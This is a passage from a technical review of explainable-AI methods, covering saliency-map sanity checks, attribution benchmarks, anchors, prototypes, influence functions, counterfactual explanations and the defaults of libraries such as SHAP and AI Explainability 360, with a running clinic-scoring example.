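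This is a good defence of the attribution values, and the full paper by Adebayo and colleagues measured the correlation both with and without signs. It is a weaker defence of the heat maps, because many displays show only the size of each attribution. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisation needed more work and said that they hadn't shown the methods to be trustworthy. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook, which publishes the attribution library Captum, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's pattern into the map. They reported that the conclusions for images don't transfer directly to text.

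Another response was to change the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the possible labels compete for each pixel, which lets gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the sanity checks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks used in the original sanity checks made saliency methods likely to fail. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, both a trained and a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map would then look the same for both. They built tasks without this problem, including one in which each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for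 a random one.

That result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But with an ordinary photograph of one centred object, a user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on the test. They proved that the usual measure of similarity between maps rewards noise, so a method that returned random speckle would score almost perfectly. They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When they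 instead tested the methods by covering parts of the picture with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

Both critical papers accept that an explanation has to depend on the model. A map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized is therefore suspect, but a map that changes greatly may just be noisy. Researchers still use this test as evidence in favor of an explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its new image model's maps changed greatly under random weights, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion doesn't follow if noise would produce the same result.

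### Later benchmarks

The methods with the strongest axioms don't score better than others in recent comparisons. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the following scores for image attributions. "Peak on object" is the share of maps whose highest point falls on the labelled object. Pixel flipping erases pixels in order of importance, and a lower score means the output falls faster. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

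| Method | Peak on object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.448 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.635 | 5.83 | 1.203 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.727 | 5.29 | 1.273 |

SmoothGrad scored best on all three measures, although its attributions need not sum to any particular value. On pixel flipping, integrated gradients scored almost the same as the plain gradient. But the measures have biases. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, which inevitably makes its maps less sensitive to small changes. A network may also rely on an object's surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, so a faithful map may highlight pixels outside the object. Pixel flipping is the most relevant to faithfulness, but it feeds the network damaged images.

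Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that sensitivity tests have a further bias because they largely ignore whether the network's output changed between the two pictures. If it did, a faithful map should change too, but the tests count that change as a fault in the attribution method. The paper proposes a stricter definition of similar inputs and uses a generative network to produce inputs that meet it.

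Researchers have also continued to worry that attribution maps reflect the picture more than the model. *Feature salience* (2026) tested integrated gradients and four other methods on networks trained on different sets of pictures. A watermark was related to the label in some sets, unrelated to it in others, and absent from the rest. According to the study, a feature's visual prominence drives the attributions more than its usefulness for the task. A user who sees a highlighted watermark therefore can't safely infer that the network learned to rely on it.

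Benchmarks can also hide the differences they are meant to measure. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares gradient × input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME on tabular data, but first converts every attribution to its absolute size as a share of the total. For the sickness score, this would give each symptom one half, whether the original values were the gradient's −3 and −3 or integrated gradients' +1 and +1 or −0.5 and −0.5.

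## Explanations by rules, examples and counterfactuals

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods give each feature a number. Other post-hoc methods return a rule, a set of typical cases, the training examples behind a prediction, or a changed input that would have led to a different decision. These explanations provide information that feature attributions don't, but most are harder to compute or use safely.

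Some of these methods explain a decision rather than a score, so the sickness-score example needs a cut-off. Suppose a clinic treats anyone who scores 4 or more. It would treat patients with only a fever or only a cough, and turn away patients with both symptoms or neither.

### Anchors: a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction

A LIME explanation doesn't indicate which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, illustrate this in *Anchors* (2018) with a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who generalizes from this will wrongly expect "not" to make a sentence containing "not good" more positive.

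Their alternative, an anchor, is an if-then rule that is true of the input and almost guarantees the model's prediction. For the first sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts "positive". Like LIME, the method runs the model on altered copies of the input. It judges a rule A for an input x by two quantities, where z is a random altered copy:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

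coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives an example in which four words from a restaurant review lead to a positive prediction with a precision of 0.97. The rule's coverage is 0.12, so it applies to about one in eight altered copies of the review.

Suppose that each symptom appears independently in half of the altered copies of the patient whom the clinic turned away. The rule "has a fever" has a precision of 1/2, because half of the copies with a fever have no cough, and the clinic treats those. The rule "has a cough" also has a precision of 1/2. The rule "has a fever and a cough" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4, so it is the anchor. The method doesn't have to divide the joint effect of −8 between the symptoms.

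The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method builds rules up gradually:

1. Start with an empty rule, which every copy satisfies.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that is true of the input.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules and keep the best 10.
4. Record any rule that meets the precision threshold and has higher coverage than the best one so far. Repeat from step 2 until no candidate could have higher coverage.

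Step 3 is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm must find the best of several options without wasting trials. Here the options are rules, and each trial runs the model on one altered copy that satisfies the rule. The trial scores 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. It repeatedly samples the rule with the highest average and the other rule with the highest upper limit, until the second is unlikely to be better than the first by more than a small tolerance. The algorithm therefore runs the model few times on clearly poor rules. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

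Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw one or two explanations and then predicted the model's output on new cases, choosing "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Two models predicted income and re-arrest, and a third answered questions about pictures. These are the results after one explanation:

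| Task | Correct when they answered: LIME | Anchors | Share answered: LIME | Anchors | Seconds per case: LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Re-arrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Picture 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

After a second explanation, LIME scored slightly higher than anchors on income (89.9% against 87.4%) but much lower on re-arrest (72.9% against 95.8%). The students were faster with anchors throughout, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

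The students with anchors made few mistakes partly because they answered fewer questions. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives roughly the share of all questions they got right. For income after one explanation, this is about 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, and LIME's figure is higher in all six comparisons. Anchors mainly helped the students recognise when they didn't know what the model would do. That is useful where a wrong guess could do harm, but it isn't the same as understanding more of the model.

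Anchors work worst near a decision boundary. When the income model gave a person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of the person's 12 features, and a rule that long covers almost nobody else. The precision guarantee also applies only to the altered copies, which may not resemble real inputs. For pictures, the method keeps the patches named in the rule and superimposes another image on the rest. *GANchors* (2019) objects that the results don't represent the data the model learned from. For text, *A Sea of Words* proves that anchors for simple if-then models can omit an important word when it occurs many times in the document.

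The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that checking a rule's precision takes extensive sampling, especially with many features. It adds that the method has to divide continuous features such as age into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes reusing rules from earlier explanations to reduce the computation.

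### Prototypes: typical cases and exceptions

A doctor may find it more useful to see similar past patients than a list of weights. Prototype methods choose a few real cases to represent a large dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, warn that people over-generalise from typical examples. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, therefore also chooses "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly.

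MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two sets of cases. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two cases are. If x and x′ are cases in the dataset and z and z′ are prototypes, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

The choice of prototypes doesn't affect the first term. The second lowers the total when the prototypes resemble the data, and the third raises it when they resemble one another. A low total therefore requires prototypes that are representative and varied. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the case that lowers the total most. It then selects as criticisms the cases whose average similarity to the data differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes. An extra term in the objective keeps the criticisms varied.

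The evidence that showing prototypes with criticisms helps people is thin. In a pilot study, three participants answered 21 questions each, assigning new images to one of two groups after seeing all the images, a random sample, prototypes alone, or prototypes with criticisms. One participant found prototypes with criticisms less confusing than searching for patterns in "a ton of images".

ProtoDash, by Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), gives each prototype a weight and can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. It looks for non-negative weights w that maximise

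Σ wⱼμⱼ − ½ ΣΣ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the average similarity of candidate zⱼ to the cases that the prototypes should represent. Suppose six of ten patients have only a fever and four have only a cough. Let similarity be 1 between patients with the same symptom and 0 otherwise. A fever patient has a μ of 0.6 and a cough patient a μ of 0.4, so ProtoDash picks a fever patient first, with a weight of 0.6. Another fever patient would add nothing, because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so ProtoDash picks a cough patient next, with a weight of 0.4. In this simple case the weights equal each group's share of the data.

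At each step, ProtoDash picks the candidate whose weight, when increased from zero, raises the objective fastest, and then recalculates all the weights. On retail data, Gurumoorthy and colleagues found this over three times faster than testing the full gain from each candidate, with almost the same results. They used it to find which of a retailer's regular customers best represented the members of its loyalty programme. Of the 100 prototypes with the largest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year. The paper gives no figure for 100 customers chosen in a simpler way, such as by spending, so the result doesn't show how much ProtoDash contributed.

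Prototypes can show which past cases a new one resembles. Given one loan applicant to represent, ProtoDash returns a weighted list of similar past applicants. But neither algorithm needs to use the model, so the list would be the same for two models that make opposite decisions about the applicant, unless the kernel measures similarity by the model's internal representation of each case. Kim and colleagues left the use of such kernels to evaluate models for future work. An organisation also has to choose the kernel and the number of prototypes, and it may be unable to show an applicant other people's records.

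### Influence functions: which training examples mattered

Influence functions trace a prediction back to particular training examples. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts this approach with heat maps over the words of a text. Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions from statistics into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They wanted to know how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by removing the example and training the model again, but repeating this for every example would take far too long.

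An influence function estimates the answer from the trained model. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one case. The influence of a training example z on a test case t is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying −H⁻¹ by ∇L(z) gives the shift in the parameters when z gets slightly more weight in training. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(t) gives the change in the test loss. With n training examples, removing z changes the test loss by about −I(z, t)/n.

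For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ predicts a hospital stay of θ days for everyone and learns from five stays of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 days. With a loss of ½(θ − y)² for a stay of y days, the best θ is the average, 4. The gradient for each stay is θ − y and H is 1, so removing a stay changes θ by about (θ − y)/5. For the 8-day stay, this estimate is −0.8. Retraining without that stay gives a θ of 3, a change of −1. The estimate gets closer to the actual change as the dataset grows.

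For a model with p parameters, computing and inverting H takes time of order np² + p³, which is impractical for a large network. Koh and Liang reduced this to roughly order np by using methods that multiply H by a vector without writing out the matrix. Their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

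In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, influence helped identify the cause of a model's errors when feature weights did not. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model trained on the altered data misclassified many children in the test set. The weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

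In another experiment, they mislabeled a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss or checking at random. They also used influence to attack a network that distinguished dogs from fish. Each attack targeted one test image that the network had originally classified correctly, and made a change to one training image that was too small to see. The attacks reversed the prediction for 57% of these test images.

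### The dispute over influence in deep networks

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights can meet these conditions, but deep networks generally don't. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining for networks of different sizes. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, using the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it:

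| Network | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| Small network from Koh and Liang's design | 0.87 |
| LeNet | 0.51 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 |

The correlation also depended on how the network was trained. Removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut it from 0.97 to 0.51 for a tiny network trained on flower measurements. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

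The poor ImageNet result may be due as much to the test as to the method. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Further training can therefore outweigh the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also questioned the procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

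Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) proposed a fuller explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution, whereas an influence function describes changes near the existing one.
- Practical calculations add a damping term so that H can be inverted, and this keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
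- If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved relationship with a straight line.
- Software solves the equation involving H only approximately.

The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. Bae and colleagues regard these parts as differences in what is being measured rather than errors. They defined the proximal Bregman response function, which measures the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to their original values. Influence functions approximated this effect well, and the response function can still help find mislabelled examples.

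This is a convincing defence of the calculation, but it gives up the original interpretation. Someone who asks whether the model would have refused their loan if it had never seen a certain case is asking about retraining, and for deep networks, influence functions may not answer that question. The starting point of retraining also can't explain most of the poor results that Basu and colleagues found, because they too restarted from the trained parameters.

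Later research has questioned whether removing one example is the right test. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions for language models, points out that the leave-one-out effect is very sensitive to randomness in retraining and can miss the effects of groups. For example, if a dataset contains many near-copies of an example, removing one may change nothing. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up more accurate estimates for each member.

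Outliers can also make influential examples less useful as explanations for users. In the hospital-stay model, the 8-day stay had the most influence because the model fitted it worst. Koh and Liang found the same pattern in logistic regression, where examples with a high loss get more influence and outliers can dominate the parameters. This is useful for finding bad data, but the same few outliers may come up for many predictions and tell an individual applicant little. Influence functions also need the training data and the model's gradients, so an outside user who can only query the model can't compute them.

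### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

The clinic's patient with both a fever and a cough has a score of 2. Removing either symptom raises the score to 5, and the clinic would then treat the patient. These counterfactuals show that the clinic turns patients away for having a second symptom. The SHAP values don't show this fault. With a symptom-free patient as the baseline, each symptom gets +1, which might suggest that losing one would lower the score.

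To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. The search raises λ, the weight on reaching the desired output, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The recommended distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change in income count for little if incomes vary widely. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favours solutions that change only a few features.

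The choice of distance can decide whether the answer makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then asked what would give a student with a below-average prediction an average one. For one white student, the answers were:

| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
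|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 2.7 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Squared distance | 2.9 | 18.4 | −1.0 |
| Squared distance, race limited to 0 or 1 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Recommended distance, race limited to 0 or 1 | 2.7 | 34.9 | 0 |

A race of −1 is meaningless, and a grade average of 8.4 is far outside the normal range. Only the last row describes a possible student. For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactuals found with the recommended distance changed their race to white and raised their exam scores, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the predictions are independent of race, because it describes only one of many ways to change the prediction.

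In pictures, the same kind of search often finds changes too small for a person to see. Researchers already knew that such changes, called adversarial perturbations, fool a network. Even a realistic counterfactual may be useless as advice. For example, some explanations for a network that predicted diabetes gave a different insulin level two hours after a test, which a patient can't simply choose. The method has no model of cause and effect, so it doesn't account for what else would change along the way.

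One remedy is to offer several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggested collecting the different answers that the search finds from different random starting points. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, instead makes variety part of the objective. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together, rewarding those that reach the desired output, stay close to the original and differ from one another. The reward for variety is the determinant of a table of similarities:

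diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance(cᵢ, cⱼ))

For two counterfactuals with similarity s, DiCE's diversity score is 1 − s². Identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, so they score 0. For the patient, "no fever" and "no cough" differ in two features, so their similarity is 1/3 and they score 8/9. DiCE also lets users hold features such as age fixed. Someone still has to know which features a person can change and decide how strongly to favour variety over closeness, since a more varied set usually includes larger changes.

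Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere introduced the contrastive explanations method (CEM) in 2018. It explains a classification by both what is present in the input and what is missing. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the same classification. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the classification, so its absence is part of the reason for the decision. To keep these additions realistic, CEM can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal inputs. The autoencoder rebuilds unusual inputs poorly, and CEM penalises additions that lead to poorly rebuilt inputs.

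For example, the clinic would treat a patient whose only symptom is a fever. The fever is the pertinent positive because it is enough for a score of 5. A cough is the pertinent negative because it would lower the score to 2. With a symptom-free baseline, SHAP gives the fever +5 and the cough 0, so the attribution does not show that treatment depends on the patient having no cough.

CEM is less useful for the patient with both symptoms. No symptom is missing, so there is no pertinent negative. The pertinent positive is empty because the clinic would also turn away somebody with no symptoms. The method also needs a value that means "absent" for each feature, and an applicant's age or income has no obvious baseline of this kind.

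## The open-source libraries

Most people who used LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search installed a library and called a function instead of programming the method. The library's developers had already chosen many of the settings that the methods don't specify, such as the baseline and the number of altered inputs, and some changed the methods themselves.

### Nine libraries

| Library | Maker and first release | Main contents | Intended users and design |
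|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Hyperion Gray, 2016 | Weights of linear models, decision paths in trees, a version of LIME for text | Developers debugging models; the same few functions work with several machine-learning packages |
| lime | Marco Tulio Ribeiro, 2016 | LIME for text, tables and images | Anyone who can run a model on new inputs |
| SHAP | Scott Lundberg, University of Washington, 2017 | Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP, Deep SHAP, plots | Data scientists; a fast algorithm for each type of model |
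| Skater | DataScience.com, later Oracle, 2017 | Rule-based models, decision trees, local explanations like LIME's | Company data-science teams |
| DALEX | Przemysław Biecek, 2018 | Plots of the output against each feature, LIME, SHAP | Users of the R language; a common wrapper for comparing models |
| Alibi | Seldon, 2019 | Anchors, contrastive explanations, counterfactuals | Engineers who run models in production |
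| InterpretML | Microsoft, 2019 | The readable Explainable Boosting Machine, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Data scientists choosing between readable and black-box models; one interface for both |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM, August 2019 | Rule learners, prototypes, contrastive explanations | Data scientists, with a web demonstration for other people |
| Captum | Facebook, October 2019 | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM | Developers of PyTorch neural networks; can score internal neurons as well as inputs |

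InterpretML stands out because its main component is a model rather than an explanation method. The model, called the Explainable Boosting Machine, is a generalised additive model with some terms for pairs of features. Caruana, who helped to write InterpretML, and his colleagues fitted a similar model to the pneumonia data. An Explainable Boosting Machine is built from many small decision trees, most of which use a single feature. Adding up the trees for a feature gives that feature's curve, so the user can read the model directly.

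Suppose an Explainable Boosting Machine has learned the sickness score perfectly from a population in which half the people have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, it starts from the average score of 3, adds 0.5 for the fever and 0.5 for the cough, and subtracts 2 for the combination. The total is 2. SHAP splits the −2 equally between the symptoms, so each gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The Explainable Boosting Machine shows the −2 as a separate term, so the reader can see that the combination lowers the score.

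There are fewer independent implementations than libraries. InterpretML runs Kernel SHAP by passing the model and data to the shap package. Alibi, which later added SHAP, imports the same package, as Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* shows. Matching Kernel SHAP values from the two libraries therefore don't confirm each other independently, because the same code computes both.

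### A few lines of code

This code trains a tree ensemble to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then explains the first person's prediction:

```python
import shap, xgboost

trees = xgboost.XGBClassifier().fit(people, over_50k)
explainer = shap.Explainer(trees)
values = explainer(people)
shap.plots.waterfall(values[0])
```

The last line draws a waterfall plot, which starts at the model's average output and adds a bar for each feature, red if the feature raises the output and blue if it lowers it, until it reaches the output for this person. By default the plot has at most ten rows, and the last one combines the least important features. In SHAP's *waterfall plot* tutorial, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of a high income. The tutorial says that finding out why would require a closer look at the data.

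According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), a redesign in August 2020 introduced the `shap.Explainer` object, which picks an algorithm to suit the model and data, so the user's code doesn't have to name one. The redesign also moved the methods for hiding features into a separate part of the library. This made the choice of value function clearer to programmers who read the code, but a user can still get a plot without knowing there was a choice.

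### Background data

The code above gives the explainer a model but no background data, so SHAP uses the tree-based rule that Sundararajan and Najmi found unclear. If the fourth line were `shap.Explainer(trees, people)`, the library would use the marginal rule instead. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that this rule is the default whenever the user supplies background data. The extra argument therefore changes the value function, but the plot doesn't show which one the library used.

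When the user does supply a table, SHAP by default keeps at most 100 rows of it as background data. In the population where half the people have each symptom, the SHAP value of fever for a patient with both symptoms is −0.5 when the whole population is the background. With 100 randomly chosen people as the background, the value has a standard error of about 0.15, so −0.35 or −0.65 would be unsurprising. TreeSHAP calculates the value exactly for those 100 people, but the user may think it is exact for everyone in the table. Since May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it drops rows, but at a level that Python hides by default.

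### Sample count

Kernel SHAP samples random combinations of features, which TreeSHAP does not need to do. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide gives the default as 2M + 2,048 combinations for M features, and the RAPIDS GPU libraries use the same number. With 11 features, this covers every combination. With 30, it covers 2,108 out of about a billion, and if there are also 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 210,000 runs of the model.

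This running time gives users a reason to shrink the background data. A tutorial for the Contextual AI library, which calls SHAP, shows a warning that using 891 *Titanic* passengers could be slow, with a suggestion to summarise them as fewer weighted cases. Another warning in the output says that the next version of SHAP would change Kernel SHAP's feature selection to keep only ten features by default. Every other feature would then get a value of zero, even if the model used it.

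The name "Kernel SHAP" covers different calculations in different libraries. PnPXAI's KernelShap uses 25 samples and a baseline of zeros by default. ModelOriented's Kernel SHAP, written for R, defaults to 200 background rows and does the full calculation for up to eight features. A paper that reports only "we used Kernel SHAP" leaves out settings needed to reproduce its numbers.

### Output scale

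For the XGBoost classifier in the code above, the SHAP values are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a high income to the probability of a lower one. For a random forest from scikit-learn, the same call returns values in probabilities. A log-odds value doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, since +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73% but raises a probability of 95% only to 98%.

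The user can ask for explanations on the probability scale, but for tree models this works only with the marginal rule, which requires background data. Changing the scale may therefore also change the value function. Another option, `approximate`, replaces Shapley values with Saabas scores, which lack the consistency of Shapley values. SHAP's documentation warns about this, but the library returns both in the same format.

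### The pictures

The plots' default settings can make a correct explanation unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested SHAP and LIME plots in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, four languages written from right to left. Text-recognition software, run on 200 feature labels in each language, had character error rates from 0.820 to 0.979, so the labels were almost useless, although the numbers beside them were valid.

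The fault was in Matplotlib, the general plotting library that draws the labels. A 2026 update fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian but broke a common workaround in all four languages without producing an error message.

### IBM's case for several kinds of explanation

AI Explainability 360 started from a different idea of what people need. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argued that a doctor may want to see similar patients, a rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, and a regulator may want to understand the whole model. The first version contained eight methods, and neither LIME nor SHAP was among them:

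- Two methods learn readable models made of rules.
- ProtoDash finds typical cases.
- The contrastive explanations method (CEM) finds what is present and what is missing, and a second version does this for complex images.
- ProfWeight uses an accurate neural network to reweight the training data for a simpler model.
- TED learns from training data that includes people's explanations as well as the correct answers.
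- DIP-VAE looks for meaningful features in a collection of images.

To help users choose, the paper offers a small decision tree of questions. Does the user want a fixed explanation or an interactive one? Should it explain the data or the model? If the model, should it cover one prediction or all of them? Is the model itself readable, or does it need a post-hoc explanation? The last question is about form, such as features or example cases. Arya and colleagues follow the tree for three people at a bank:

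| Person | What they want | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Similar applicants, to check one recommendation | ProtoDash |
| Rejected applicant | Features to change | CEM |
| Executive | A simpler model that imitates the whole system | ProfWeight |

The tree is useful for separating these needs. It also exposes gaps in the toolkit, which at launch had nothing for interactive explanations or for plots of a whole model's behaviour. But the tree stops before some of the hardest choices. It puts LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals on the same branch, as post-hoc explanations of one prediction in terms of its features. Although these methods gave conflicting answers for the patient with both symptoms, the tree has no question to help a user choose among them, and none about the baseline.

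### How IBM changed the methods

One of the rule learners, Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, originally needed an integer-programming solver, specialised software that can be expensive. IBM replaced the solver with a search that keeps only the most promising rules at each step. In IBM's tests, this "light" version gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and simplicity than the original but a better one than earlier rule learners. That loss is reasonable for software that anyone can run, but the original paper's results don't necessarily apply to the toolkit's version.

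IBM also added feature scores to methods that hadn't produced them. ProtoDash returns whole cases, which Arya and colleagues thought less experienced users might find hard to interpret. The toolkit therefore scores each feature by how closely the applicant matches the prototype:

score = exp(−|applicant's value − prototype's value| / standard deviation)

If an applicant earns 40,000, the prototype earns 45,000 and the standard deviation is 10,000, income gets a score of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. An exact match gets 1, the highest possible score. The paper calls this score "feature importance", but the formula doesn't involve the model, so a feature the model doesn't use still gets 1 if the applicant and the prototype match on it.

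The toolkit included two metrics for judging feature attributions, which Arya and colleagues believed no other explainability toolkit had. The faithfulness metric replaces each feature in turn with a base value and checks whether the features with the largest scores cause the largest falls in the model's confidence. The monotonicity metric starts from the base values, restores the features with positive scores from least to most important, and checks whether the model's confidence rises at every step.

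Exact Shapley values can fail the monotonicity test. With the sickness score as the output and a symptom-free patient as the base, both symptoms have a Shapley value of +1, but restoring them one at a time takes the score from 0 to 5 and then down to 2. A user who relied on the test here would reject a correct calculation. The faithfulness metric is undefined in this case because it is a correlation, and the two attributions are equal, as are the two outputs. Arya and colleagues present the metrics as rough proxies for quality and note that the monotonicity test assumes independent features.

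The second release added LIME and several variants of SHAP, bringing the total to ten methods. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020) cite this as evidence that the toolkit's design makes new methods easy to add. The code came from the methods' authors, so the toolkit also adopted the defaults in that code.

The same paper compares 14 toolkits across six categories: explanations of data, readable models, local post-hoc methods, global post-hoc methods, models that explain their own predictions, and metrics. AI Explainability 360 covers all six, no other toolkit covers more than four, and Alibi and Captum cover one each. However, IBM chose the categories, and a single category can include quite different methods. Alibi's rules, contrastive explanations and counterfactuals, for example, all count as local post-hoc methods.

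### Stars and downloads

By 9 September 2021, AI Explainability 360 had 923 stars on GitHub and 26,218 downloads from PyPI, the main index of Python packages, according to Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*. The downloads averaged about 35 a day over two years. The project's Slack channel had 261 users. In 2024, GitHub listed 1,612 followers for the project, a figure that appears to be its star count.

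SHAP and LIME spread much further. Zia and Malik call them the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods. LIME had been cited more than 21,000 times by January 2025, which also suggests wide adoption. But citations measure attention from researchers, so they can't be compared directly with downloads.

People may star a project just to bookmark it. Download counts include repeat installations, automated tests and packages installed as dependencies. For example, installing AI Explainability 360 with its SHAP component also downloads the shap package, whether or not the user ever runs it. Download counts can also miss users. SHAP's documentation notes that XGBoost has its own built-in version of TreeSHAP, so people can compute SHAP values without downloading SHAP. These figures don't measure whether anyone read an explanation or changed a decision because of it.

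Download counts don't show whether a project is well maintained. The *aix360* page on DepScope, a site that rates software packages, recorded 385 downloads of AI Explainability 360 a week in April 2026, or about 55 a day, which is more than the average for its first two years. The same page gave the package 0 out of 25 for maintenance.

### Maintenance up to 2026

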